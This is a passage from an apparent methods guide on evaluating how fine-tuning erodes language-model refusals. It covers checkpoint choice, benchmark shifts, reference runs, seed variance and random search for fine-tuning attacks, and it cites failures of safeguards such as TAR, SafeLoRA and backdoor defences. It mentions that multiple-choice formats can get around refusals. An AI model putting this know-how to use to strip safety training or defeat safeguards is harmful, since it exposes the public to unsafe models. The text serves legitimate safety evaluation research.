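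Validation loss can also make comparisons between configurations fairer. A gentle configuration may preserve refusals only because the model has learned less, which was a problem with the evidence on harmless fine-tuning. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing two learning rates on the same model and data, at checkpoints with the same validation loss. If one learning rate still damages refusals more, the difference is unlikely to come simply from how well the model fits the data.

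## Which other checks show that a set-up is realistic?

A set-up is more likely to be realistic if fine-tuning improved the model at its task without ruining it for other uses, because few people would knowingly keep a model that failed either test. Researchers can check both by using held-out task examples and general benchmarks, and by reading the model's answers. They can also compare the run with a reference run, a clean model given the same fine-tuning, or a published result. These checks can show whether a user might have accepted the resulting model, but not how many people use the configuration.

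### Gain on the task

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety studies should choose their settings by task performance. They fine-tuned four chat models, two from the Llama family (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), on five harmless datasets. A program can check the answers in four of these: GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). The fifth, Alpaca, has no standard measure of success. The researchers tried four LoRA settings, combining rank 16 or 64 with adapters on either the query and value matrices or all linear layers, and evaluated each run after each of five epochs:

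$$4 \times 5 \times 4 \times 5 = 400 \text{ checkpoints}.$$

They tested safety with 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers.

Accuracy was generally highest after the fifth epoch, whereas harm often peaked in the first two epochs and then fell. By the end of training, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen-4B was usually safer. Only Llama-1B became more harmful on average. A study that stopped after one epoch would therefore have overstated the harm for users who keep the most accurate checkpoint. Users who choose a checkpoint by validation loss might end up with a more harmful one, since O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss was lowest at about two epochs, though on different data.

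Fine-tuning can raise accuracy partly by teaching a model the expected answer format. Before fine-tuning, Llama-1B scored 19% on ARC, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, and 42% on BoolQ, where guessing would give about 50%. It probably often failed to answer in a form that the scoring program recognised. Fine-tuning raised the scores to 69% and 87%, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the rise came from improved ability in science or reading. Giving the original model a few solved examples in its prompt would help to separate improved ability from better formatting.

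The researchers only partly followed their own advice. They chose the rank, layers and epoch by accuracy, but kept the learning rate at $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and set $\alpha$ equal to the rank, as the Unsloth library recommends. The product $\alpha\eta$, used earlier to measure the size of an adapter's first updates, was 0.0032 at rank 16 and 0.0128 at rank 64, compared with 0.032 for the best learning rate in the Baseten sweep. A user who also tuned the learning rate might have got a more accurate model and a different amount of damage.

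### Benchmark shifts

Two fine-tuning runs can teach a task equally well but produce very different models. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to choose the right software tool for a request. They trained for two epochs and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Configuration | Tool task | MMLU (general knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) | HumanEval (programming) | Average of six general tests |
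|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.2 | 71.8 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| Learning rate $10^{-5}$, batch 16 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| Learning rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$, batch 64 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 54.3 |

The higher rate improved the task score by 1.03 points, which is one question on a test of 97. Someone who chose by task score alone would have picked it and lost almost half of the model's ability to follow instructions. Joshi and colleagues also could not use the training loss to tell the damaging configurations from the others.

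Across three tasks and two training methods, the highest learning rate lowered scores by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer, but by only 3 to 8 points on the others. A study that reported only MMLU would have missed most of this damage. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and it is usually scored by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the four options, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

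After fine-tuning on questions from the American bar exam, the model's MMLU score barely changed (71.8 before, 71.6 after), but its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 77.2 to 65.2. A steady MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that a model has kept its safety training.

TAR, the defence meant to keep a model from providing knowledge useful for weapons, had an even more uneven effect. Qi and colleagues tested both released versions of TAR on more benchmarks than its developers had used.

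| Test | Before TAR | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Judging by MMLU, TAR made the model noticeably but tolerably worse. But it left the model almost unable to solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, often because the model wrote nonsense. TAR also weakened refusals outside biology. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, the share that the model fulfilled rose from 22% to 58% with the first version and to 32% with the second.

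A useful set of benchmarks can be small. Joshi and colleagues measured nine kinds of ability, then looked for sets of three that would lead to the same choice of configuration as all nine. The combination of MMLU, harder mathematics problems and the refusal test led to the same choice on all three of their tasks. They had picked this set using only one of the tasks, so its success on the other two is reasonable evidence that it generalises. The set includes two tests with written answers, one of which measures safety directly.

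A steady score on general capability tests can't replace a measurement of the behaviour that a study is about. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, examined two released models whose developers had trained them to misbehave less when acting as agents but had reported no capability tests. Both models had lost accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Further training on harmless data restored the accuracy but also removed up to 88% of the improvement in behaviour in one model and 39% in the other. These results come from single runs.

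### Coherence of the answers

A safety score can be wrong if the model no longer writes proper answers. ARC's training answers are single letters, and some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on it began to answer safety prompts with single letters too. Llama Guard often marked these replies as unsafe. In an example from BoolQ, a user asked for a guide to destroying evidence of a killing, the model replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked the reply as unsafe.

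The effect on harm rates was large. Fine-tuning on ARC raised the rate from 7% to 36% for the most accurate version of Qwen-8B, and from 27% to 49% for Qwen-4B. A researcher who hadn't read the answers could have reported that training on school science questions severely damages a model's safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token when another model, here GPT-2, predicts the text:

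$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{GPT-2}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right).$$

Garbled text is hard to predict, so it has a high perplexity. Qi and colleagues measured the perplexity of models' answers to 100 harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for TAR's first version and 16.4 for its second, which had suppressed dangerous knowledge more thoroughly than the first.

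Perplexity doesn't reveal some failures, because endless repetition and fluent answers to the wrong question are both easy to predict and so have low perplexity. Perplexity can also be high for unusual but correct text. Reading a random sample of answers is slower but identifies all of these cases.

A model that is incoherent in chat may still suit a company that only wants letters in reply to multiple-choice questions. If someone asks such a model how to hide a crime, a single letter gives them no help. A safety test in the same format as the company's task would be more relevant. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest turning the safety prompts into multiple-choice questions, and cite evidence that this format can get around a model's refusals. Ordinary prompts may therefore exaggerate the risk from the model's single-letter replies and miss the risk that it gives harmful answers to multiple-choice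 questions.

Training on short answers doesn't necessarily break a model. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a Qwen3-8B model trained to give one-token verdicts on 42,000 examples about cyber harm, with no measurable change on IFEval or MMLU-Pro. Its conclusion mentions mixing classification data with instruction-following data, which may have prevented the collapse seen with ARC.

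Even when a model's answers are coherent, its measured safety can depend on the benchmark and the judge. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-8B had a much lower harm rate than the original model on SORRY-Bench but a higher one on another set of harmful prompts. When Llama-1B was trained on Alpaca, harm as rated by Llama Guard fell between the first and fifth epochs, but according to a different judge's ratings, the model complied with more requests.

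### How the choice of checkpoint affects a comparison

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used their approach to re-examine SafeLoRA, a method that edits a LoRA adapter after training. SafeLoRA uses the difference in weights between a chat model and its pretrained version to define a safety subspace, a set of directions associated with safety training. If a layer's LoRA update differs too much from its projection onto that subspace, it replaces the update with the projection.

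The researchers compared the most accurate LoRA checkpoint with two SafeLoRA checkpoints, the most accurate and the safest. Each cell in this selection of their results gives task accuracy followed by the share of harmful answers, both in percent.

| Model and data | Original | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
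| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |
| Qwen-4B, ARC | 78.2 / 27.0 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 85.9 / 5.8 | 84.8 / 4.5 |

The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint was less harmful than LoRA in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and dataset. When the researchers instead chose SafeLoRA's checkpoint by accuracy, as a practitioner probably would, it was less harmful in 11 and more harmful in five. Some of these differences are tiny, but a paper that selected checkpoints by safety would still have made the method look safer.

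Part of the safety came from undoing the fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the safest version of Llama-8B kept only

$$\frac{49.7 - 45.9}{68.5 - 45.9} \approx 17\%$$

of LoRA's gain in accuracy. The most accurate version kept 97% of the gain and still cut harm by more than half compared with LoRA, which is a much better argument for the method. The largest apparent success, Qwen-4B on ARC, is hard to interpret because SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent. Much of the fall from 48.7% to 5.8% may reflect answers that Llama Guard could judge properly.

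The comparison also gives SafeLoRA an advantage, because it includes the safest of many SafeLoRA checkpoints but not the safest LoRA checkpoint. When safety measurements are noisy, the checkpoint that scores best out of many tends to look safer than it is. A fair test would choose both checkpoints by the same rule, then measure their safety on prompts not used to choose them.

### Comparing with a reference run

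A reference run uses the same model and data as the study, but with standard settings, such as a library's defaults or those in a published guide. If the study's run causes damage and the reference run doesn't, the study's settings are probably responsible. If both cause similar damage, the finding doesn't depend on the study's particular settings.

Comparing two configurations is fair only if both runs have learned the task about equally well, since a run with gentler hyperparameters can look safer merely because it learned less. Researchers can train each configuration for several different lengths of time and compare runs that score the same on held-out examples. A checkpoint from the middle of a longer run is a weaker substitute because it hasn't had the small final updates that come as the learning rate decays.

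Each configuration also needs several seeds. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores varied surprisingly even after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so a small gap between two single runs may be noise. With $n$ seeds for each configuration, the difference in average harm and its standard error are

$$D = \bar R_{\text{study}} - \bar R_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{study}}^2 + s_{\text{ref}}^2}{n}},$$

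where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds.

Suppose five models fine-tuned with a study's settings answer 14, 17, 12, 19 and 13% of harmful requests, and five fine-tuned with the reference settings answer 8, 12, 9, 11 and 10%. The averages are 15% and 10%, so $D$ is 5 points, and its standard error is about 1.5 points. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4 standard errors either side of $D$, from 1.4 to 8.6 points. The study's settings probably do more harm, but the size of the difference is uncertain. A researcher with one run of each could have found a difference anywhere from 0 (12% against 12%) to 11 points (19% against 8%).

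Joshi and colleagues show how much a reference run can change a conclusion. An earlier study reported that ordinary fine-tuning makes models forget far more than reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions, first with the learning rate from that study's script, then with a lower rate and a smaller batch. They also repeated the reinforcement learning.

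| Training | Gain on MMLU | Change in other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$, batch 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Fine-tuning, rate $10^{-5}$, batch 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | +12.0 | −1.2 |

The gentler run learned more and forgot nothing on average, so in this case fine-tuning's apparent weakness came from the settings. In other cases the gap shrank but did not disappear. With a 1-billion-parameter model, for example, the best fine-tuning run gained 6.2 points and lost 2.7, while reinforcement learning gained 8.7 and lost 0.1.

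A badly tuned baseline can make a new method look good. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) deals with this by training the baseline at five or six learning rates, from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and comparing each run with a single run of the new method. The extra tuning favours the baseline, so a better result from the new method is more convincing.

Models with the same score on one task can still differ in ways that appear only after further training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on texts about music until the loss stopped improving, including some models whose pretraining had included part of this data. All reached nearly the same loss on music, but after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with early exposure had forgotten less about music.

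Feng and colleagues compare whole trade-off curves. For each method, they vary the training settings and keep every checkpoint that no other checkpoint beats on both measures. In a safety study, such a curve would show the least harm achievable at each level of task gain. This takes more compute than a single reference run, but the comparison doesn't depend on which level of gain the researchers chose to match.

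### Clean models and known results

Studies of attacks and safeguards also need to run the same fine-tuning on a model without the attack or safeguard. For an attack, this comparison shows how much harm the fine-tuning would have caused anyway. For a safeguard, it shows whether the test was hard enough. If fine-tuning on harmful data barely affects an undefended model, a defended model's resistance to it is little evidence that the safeguard works. Qi and colleagues ran this comparison for RepNoise, and the undefended model became highly harmful under the same attacks.

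Comparing with a clean model doesn't show that the settings are realistic, since both models can go through the same unusual fine-tuning. A clean model can also be the wrong control. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on mathematics answers that ended in a box and measured how often it boxed its answers to other questions. The rate was 10% after ordinary examples and 95% when each training answer also stated that the model always boxes its final answer. An unrelated sentence in the same place raised the rate to 63%, which the researchers couldn't explain, so comparing only with ordinary examples could overstate the effect of stating the rule.

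Reproducing a published result before changing anything helps to rule out mistakes in the code, data or scoring. Joshi and colleagues measured an average of 65.0% on six general tests for their starting model, close to the 65.5% in the paper they were re-examining, so their scoring was probably the same. But even when they chose settings only by task score, they found less forgetting than the original paper had, and could not determine why. The original researchers also told them that the published formula for one training method differed from the one used in the experiments.

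A successful reproduction can also repeat a flaw in the original, such as the fixed order of training examples in RepNoise's code.

### Reading the checks together

The results are more informative together. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 40.6% to 65.0%, but general scores fell by 33.2 points on average. The problems came with format instructions, such as using only lowercase letters, which the fine-tuned model did not follow. Accuracy alone therefore overstates how useful the model would have been to someone who needed both correct mathematics and the right format.

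| Task score | General scores and coherence | What it suggests about the set-up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | A user could plausibly keep this model. Its safety still needs its own test. | Joshi and colleagues, tool task at the lower rate |
| Rises | Knowledge steady, written answers much worse | A user who checks only the task or MMLU might keep it. | Joshi and colleagues, tool task at the higher rate |
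| Rises | Collapse | Realistic only for a narrow use, or for users who check nothing else. | *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* |
| No change | Steady | The model may have learned nothing, so intact refusals are weak evidence of safety. | FAB's simulated user with plain gradient descent (likely, as task scores were not reported) |
| Falls | Any | Few informed users would keep it. The data or the settings may be at fault. | Clean chat models that FAB's researchers trained on CodeAlpaca |

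The bottom two rows need a further check because the settings may not be at fault. A model that already does a task well has little room to improve, and poor training answers can make it worse under any settings. A reference run on the same data would show whether better settings help.

### Real users also train badly

An objection to all these checks is that a damaged model may represent users better than a carefully tuned one if many of them choose poor settings and never test the result.

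Evidence from public models partly supports this objection. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested over 2,000 fine-tuned models from four families and describes the vast majority of uploads as "low-quality or broken". A randomly chosen model scored 11 to 18 percentage points below the best official model in its family on a mix of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming questions.

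*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) also measured safety, comparing seven public fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's chat version. All seven had lost general ability, by 2 to 12 points, and six had become less safe. The seventh was 6 points safer despite losing 5 points of general ability. The two losses could also differ in size, as in a programming model that lost 12 points of general ability but only 3 of safety. The average loss of safety was about 3 points (the paper's figure of 4.9 also counts the pretrained model, which isn't a fine-tune of the chat version). The researchers picked well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these averages don't describe public models in general.

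Medical fine-tunes also vary in whether they are more or less safe than their starting models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found that two public medical versions of Qwen3 scored 1.10 and 1.55 points lower on safety than the originals. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one family of medical fine-tunes was consistently safer than its starting models, while three others were less safe.

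But uploading a model isn't the same as using it. Kahana and colleagues report that 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face account for 95% of downloads. Many broken uploads may be abandoned experiments that never answered a real user's question. What matters for the public is the harm from models that people keep. If $a(c)$ is the probability that a user keeps a model trained with configuration $c$, the average becomes

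$$\bar R_{\text{kept}} = \frac{\sum_c w(c)\,a(c)\,R(c)}{\sum_c w(c)\,a(c)}.$$

In the earlier invented example, 2% of runs used the aggressive configuration D, and the average model answered 3.8% of harmful requests. If users kept all the other models but only a quarter of those trained with D, the average would fall to 2.9%. If D's models did well on the task and users checked nothing else, users might keep all of them, and the average would stay at 3.8%.

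Careful users who measure the wrong thing are therefore more worrying than careless ones. The person who chose the higher learning rate for the tool task would have compared configurations on held-out examples, picked the one with the best score and deployed a model that had lost much of its ability to follow instructions. A study can fairly use such a configuration to represent users who select by task score alone, but it should show that the configuration has the best task score and report the loss of general ability alongside the safety result.

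A configuration that also fails on the task is harder to defend. A researcher could argue that some people deploy such models anyway, but would need evidence of how often they do, and model descriptions provide little. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), a study of 500 public models for classifying sentiment, found that about 80% lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation, and that about 88% of their authors overstated performance. Testing public models directly, as Han and Takahashi did, avoids guessing the settings. Weighting the results by downloads would bring them closer to what people use, though private models would still be missing.

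## How many settings should a study try, and how should it report them?

How many settings a study should try depends on its claim. One well-documented run is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. To show that it usually occurs, researchers need a sample of settings weighted by how often practitioners use each one. To show that an attack can't succeed, they need to search for the strongest attack within a stated budget.

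### Matching the design to the claim

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute that shows the difference between the first two designs. An earlier study reported that gradient descent with momentum beats Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives. Two later teams found settings at which that advantage disappeared. The paper calls this "proof by existence", which refutes a general claim but doesn't show which optimiser is usually better. Bell and colleagues therefore compared the two optimisers on an image-recognition task across a wide range of learning rates. Gradient descent did better over a large middle range of learning rates, while Adam did better below about 0.001 and probably at very high rates.

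For a possibility claim, extra runs are most useful for checking the measurement, for example by repeating the successful configuration with a new seed.

An average-case claim needs the weights $w(c)$, the shares of real runs that use each configuration. Researchers can draw configurations from some other distribution $q(c)$ and correct for the difference afterwards:

$$\bar R \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w(c_i)}{q(c_i)}\,R(c_i).$$

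This only works if $q$ gives every configuration that people use some chance of selection. The same sweep can then be used with several guesses about practice, which helps because there is little evidence on $w$. In the invented example with configurations A to D, the models answered 3.8% of harmful requests on average. If the share of users choosing the aggressive configuration D rose from 2% to 10%, and the share choosing A fell by the same amount, the average would be 8.7%. If a conclusion holds under every plausible guess, the study doesn't need precise weights to support it.

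If a study makes a worst-case claim, its search should favour settings that make the attack stronger, as TamperBench's search does. The search should also cover everything the attacker controls, including the schedule, the length of training and the seed.

### One at a time, grids and random search

The smallest sweep starts from one configuration and changes one setting at a time, as in the robustness test of the FAB attack. With $k$ settings and $L$ values of each, it takes $1 + k(L-1)$ runs, while a full grid takes $L^k$. For four settings with three values each, that is 9 runs instead of 81. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) recommends starting with one-at-a-time sweeps but warns that they can't detect interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another.

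Learning rate and batch size can interact strongly. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on mathematics problems with LoRA. These are four of their average accuracies, each from three runs:

| | Learning rate $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | Learning rate $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size 16 | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Batch size 128 | 15.9% | 20.3% |

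Someone who started at the top left and changed one setting at a time would see accuracy fall by 4.1 points with the larger batch and by 8.3 points with the higher learning rate. Changing both gave 20.3%, as good as the starting point, whereas adding the two separate effects would predict 7.6%. The larger batch means an eighth as many updates, and the higher learning rate makes up for this.

*ExaTune* (2026) gives a way to measure this. Let $\eta_1^2$ and $\eta_2^2$ be the shares of the variance in results that each setting explains alone, and $\eta_{12}^2$ the share that they explain jointly. The interaction strength is

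$$\Omega = \max(0,\ \eta_{12}^2 - \eta_1^2 - \eta_2^2).$$

In the table above, batch size alone explains about 10% of the variance between the four averages, learning rate alone about 8%, and their interaction the remaining 82%.

The strength of the interaction between learning rate and batch size varies between studies. In this experiment, the best learning rate for plain LoRA rose more than fivefold between batch sizes of 16 and 128, but in the Baseten sweep it barely changed. The two studies used different data and measures of success, so researchers who find a small interaction in one set-up can't safely assume it will be negligible in another. Safety outcomes may show the same interaction if noisy gradients cause part of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data.

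In a second case study, Bell and colleagues trained image classifiers under 224 combinations of learning rate, batch size, architecture and dataset. On its own, neither learning rate nor batch size had much effect on accuracy, but accuracy did not fall as long as the two increased together. Their formal test favoured an interaction by a factor of only 1.7, which is weak evidence, although the pattern appeared with all three architectures and on two of the three datasets.

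Researchers sometimes acknowledge the limits of varying one hyperparameter at a time. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on Romanian language models, sweeps seven batch sizes at a fixed learning rate and presents the results as a comparison of pairs of batch size and learning rate, rather than as the effect of batch size alone. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) finds the best learning rate for each optimiser before running one-at-a-time sweeps, and defends this design as a way to save compute. That defence is reasonable if the study claims only that results are stable near the starting configuration.

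A full grid detects interactions between settings, but uses many runs to vary settings that turn out not to matter. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) illustrates this with nine runs and two settings, only one of which has much effect. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the important setting, whereas nine random configurations test nine. The paper found that only a few hyperparameters mattered on most datasets, but which ones mattered differed between datasets, making an efficient grid hard to design in advance.

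For fine-tuning, the learning rate may well be the setting that matters most. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion for LoRA from over 3,000 experiments in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. A small grid is sensible if a study varies only the learning rate and batch size. With four or five settings, random search is usually better. It also lets researchers add runs later, or lose a few to crashed machines, without spoiling the design.

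### What a run of failures can rule out

Random search also makes it possible to calculate how much a negative result is worth. Suppose that an attack works under one configuration in five. The chance that five random tries all miss is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%,$$

so a third of researchers who tried five configurations would see no sign of the attack. It takes 14 tries to bring that chance below 5%.

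The same calculation gives an upper limit on the true success rate $p$ after $n$ failures. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of $p$ at which $n$ failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Random tries, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
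| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 tries, $3/n$ is a good approximation.

Twenty failures may be reassuring about ordinary users if the researchers drew the configurations in proportion to practice, but they are poor evidence that a determined attacker would fail. If the success rate were at the 14% limit, an attacker who made 20 random tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The same is true for any $n$ tries at the limit calculated from $n$ failures, because that limit is defined by $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. A laboratory that has made $n$ random tries without success therefore can't rule out that someone else making the same number would probably succeed.

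A guided search is better at finding strong attacks, but the calculation doesn't apply to it, because each try depends on the results of earlier ones. If the search fails, that is strong evidence for the safeguard only if the search is good at finding attacks. A study can check this by testing whether the search succeeds on an undefended model, or on a safeguard that other researchers have already broken.

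### Seeds and settings

Results vary both between settings and between seeds at the same settings. Running one configuration with twenty seeds shows how reliably it produces an effect, but not whether other configurations would. Treating those runs as evidence about other configurations is an example of what Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication, which means counting observations as independent when they aren't. Testing one fine-tuned model on 1,000 prompts has the same problem, since it measures that model precisely but includes only one training run.

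If $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation between configurations and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation between seeds, the standard error of an average over $n$ random configurations with $m$ seeds each is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_s^2/m}{n}}.$$

Suppose that harm rates vary by 10 percentage points between configurations and by 4 between seeds, and that a laboratory can afford 20 runs.

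| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 20 configurations, one seed each | 2.4 points |
| 4 configurations, five seeds each | 5.1 points |
| 1 configuration, 20 seeds | 10.0 points |

For an average-case claim, it is therefore best to spread the runs over as many configurations as possible. But with only one seed per configuration, researchers cannot tell whether an unusual result came from the settings or from chance. A practical compromise is to use one seed for most configurations and several for a few of them, including any that the paper discusses individually. The repeated configurations give an estimate of $\sigma_s$, and researchers can then estimate $\sigma_c$ by subtracting the variance due to seeds from the overall variance.

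### How the best result depends on the number of tries

People who tune a model keep their best run, and so do attackers. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) show how to estimate the best result that someone could expect from $n$ random tries. Let $\hat P(V \le v)$ be the share of observed runs with a result of at most $v$. The estimate is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\right).$$

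The first term in the brackets is the chance that all $n$ results are at most $v$, and the second is the chance that all are below $v$. The difference is the chance that the best result is exactly $v$.

In an invented example, a laboratory attacks two safeguards with five random configurations each. The attack success rates are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80% for safeguard X, and 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45% for safeguard Y.

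| Attacker's tries | Expected best against X | Expected best against Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 45.4% | 39.0% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 42.9% |

Safeguard X does better than Y against an attacker with one try, but worse against an attacker with two or more. If a paper reported only the average, it would lead readers to choose the wrong safeguard for most purposes.

Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in real comparisons. In film review classification, a simple statistical model had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below ten tries, and a neural network did better with larger budgets. They also derive a rule for comparing methods with unequal budgets. If the method with less tuning wins, tuning it more would only strengthen the result, but a win for the other method could be due to either the method or its extra tuning.

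These estimates can be unreliable with few runs. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two text classifiers using samples of 25 runs. In one sample the second classifier eventually overtook the first, while in another it never did. The paper developed confidence bands for the whole curve. Bounding the curve for the first $k$ tries at 80% confidence takes about $6.25k$ runs, so the example above would need about 31 runs per safeguard, not five. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) gives a method for extrapolating beyond the observed number of runs, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the results near the best settings.

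The curve also depends on the range of settings searched. Lourie and colleagues point out that any model looks easy to tune if the range is small enough. A developer could make a safeguard look strong by leaving the most damaging learning rates out of the search.

### Unequal tuning

A comparison can go badly wrong when every method uses the same settings, as research on LoRA shows. Dozens of papers have proposed improved versions of LoRA and reported large gains over the original. Lee and colleagues examined 64 of these papers and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

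They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. In one experiment with a small Qwen model, the best accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of one another. Across the other models and tasks, the best results of the methods they compared were typically within one or two points of one another.

The best learning rates differed much more. One variant, PiSSA, starts its adapter from the main components of the original weights instead of from zero. On the Gemma model with a batch size of 64, the comparison with plain LoRA depended entirely on the rate:

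| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| Best rate for each method | 20.5% | 20.7% |

A paper that used only the lowest of these rates could have reported a 50% relative improvement for PiSSA, and one that used only the highest could have reported that it failed. The results probably differ because PiSSA starts where the loss is about ten times as sharply curved, so it needs smaller steps.

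An independent comparison of 20 variants by He and colleagues also found that well-tuned LoRA matches or beats most of them. Neither study rules out real improvements over LoRA. Lee and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, kept the schedule and warmup fixed, and measured task performance but not refusals. They also note that at least one variant outside their comparison has beaten plain LoRA by about two points in a thorough sweep.

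When developers test a safeguard, the attack is the method they are most likely to tune too little, because they would prefer it to fail. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) found this problem in work on image classifiers. One defence, fine-pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary images, on the assumption that a backdoor depends on them. Its developers had based this assumption on backdoored networks trained with a single set of hyperparameters. Veldanda and Garg varied the learning rate, batch size, optimiser and other settings, and found networks in which ordinary images also activated the backdoor's neurons. A backdoor triggered by sunglasses worked on nearly 100% of images before fine-pruning and on 96% afterwards.

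They evaluated several other defences, and none worked against every attack. Many of those failures came from new kinds of trigger, so they don't show how much the hyperparameters mattered. The researchers advise developers to tune the attack and the defence against each other. The later failures of language model safeguards suggest that few developers took this advice.

### Cost

Sweeps can take a lot of computing time. One of the long attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 processor-hours, so the 59 random tries needed to bring the limit down to 5% would take about 2,000. Bell and colleagues used 1,138 processor-hours (roughly $775) for experiments on image classifiers much smaller than today's language models.

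To save compute, researchers can screen many configurations on a small model or with short runs, then repeat the most informative ones at full scale, although short runs would miss effects that appear late in training. Bell and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict the results of untried configurations and identify where another run would reduce uncertainty most. Much of the evidence may already exist, because most researchers try several configurations while developing an experiment, and publishing those results takes almost no extra work. But such runs are rarely a random sample, so they can't support the probability calculations above.

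A study that can't run a full sweep can still make a narrower claim. Testing three learning rates with two seeds each takes six runs and would show whether a result depends on being close to one particular rate.

### Choosing settings after seeing the results

A sweep gives researchers more chances to mistake noise for a real effect. If 20 configurations all have the same true harm rate, and noise between seeds has a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest of the 20 results will on average be about 7.5 points above the true rate. It would then be wrong to present that configuration as especially dangerous. Likewise, with 20 independent significance tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$.

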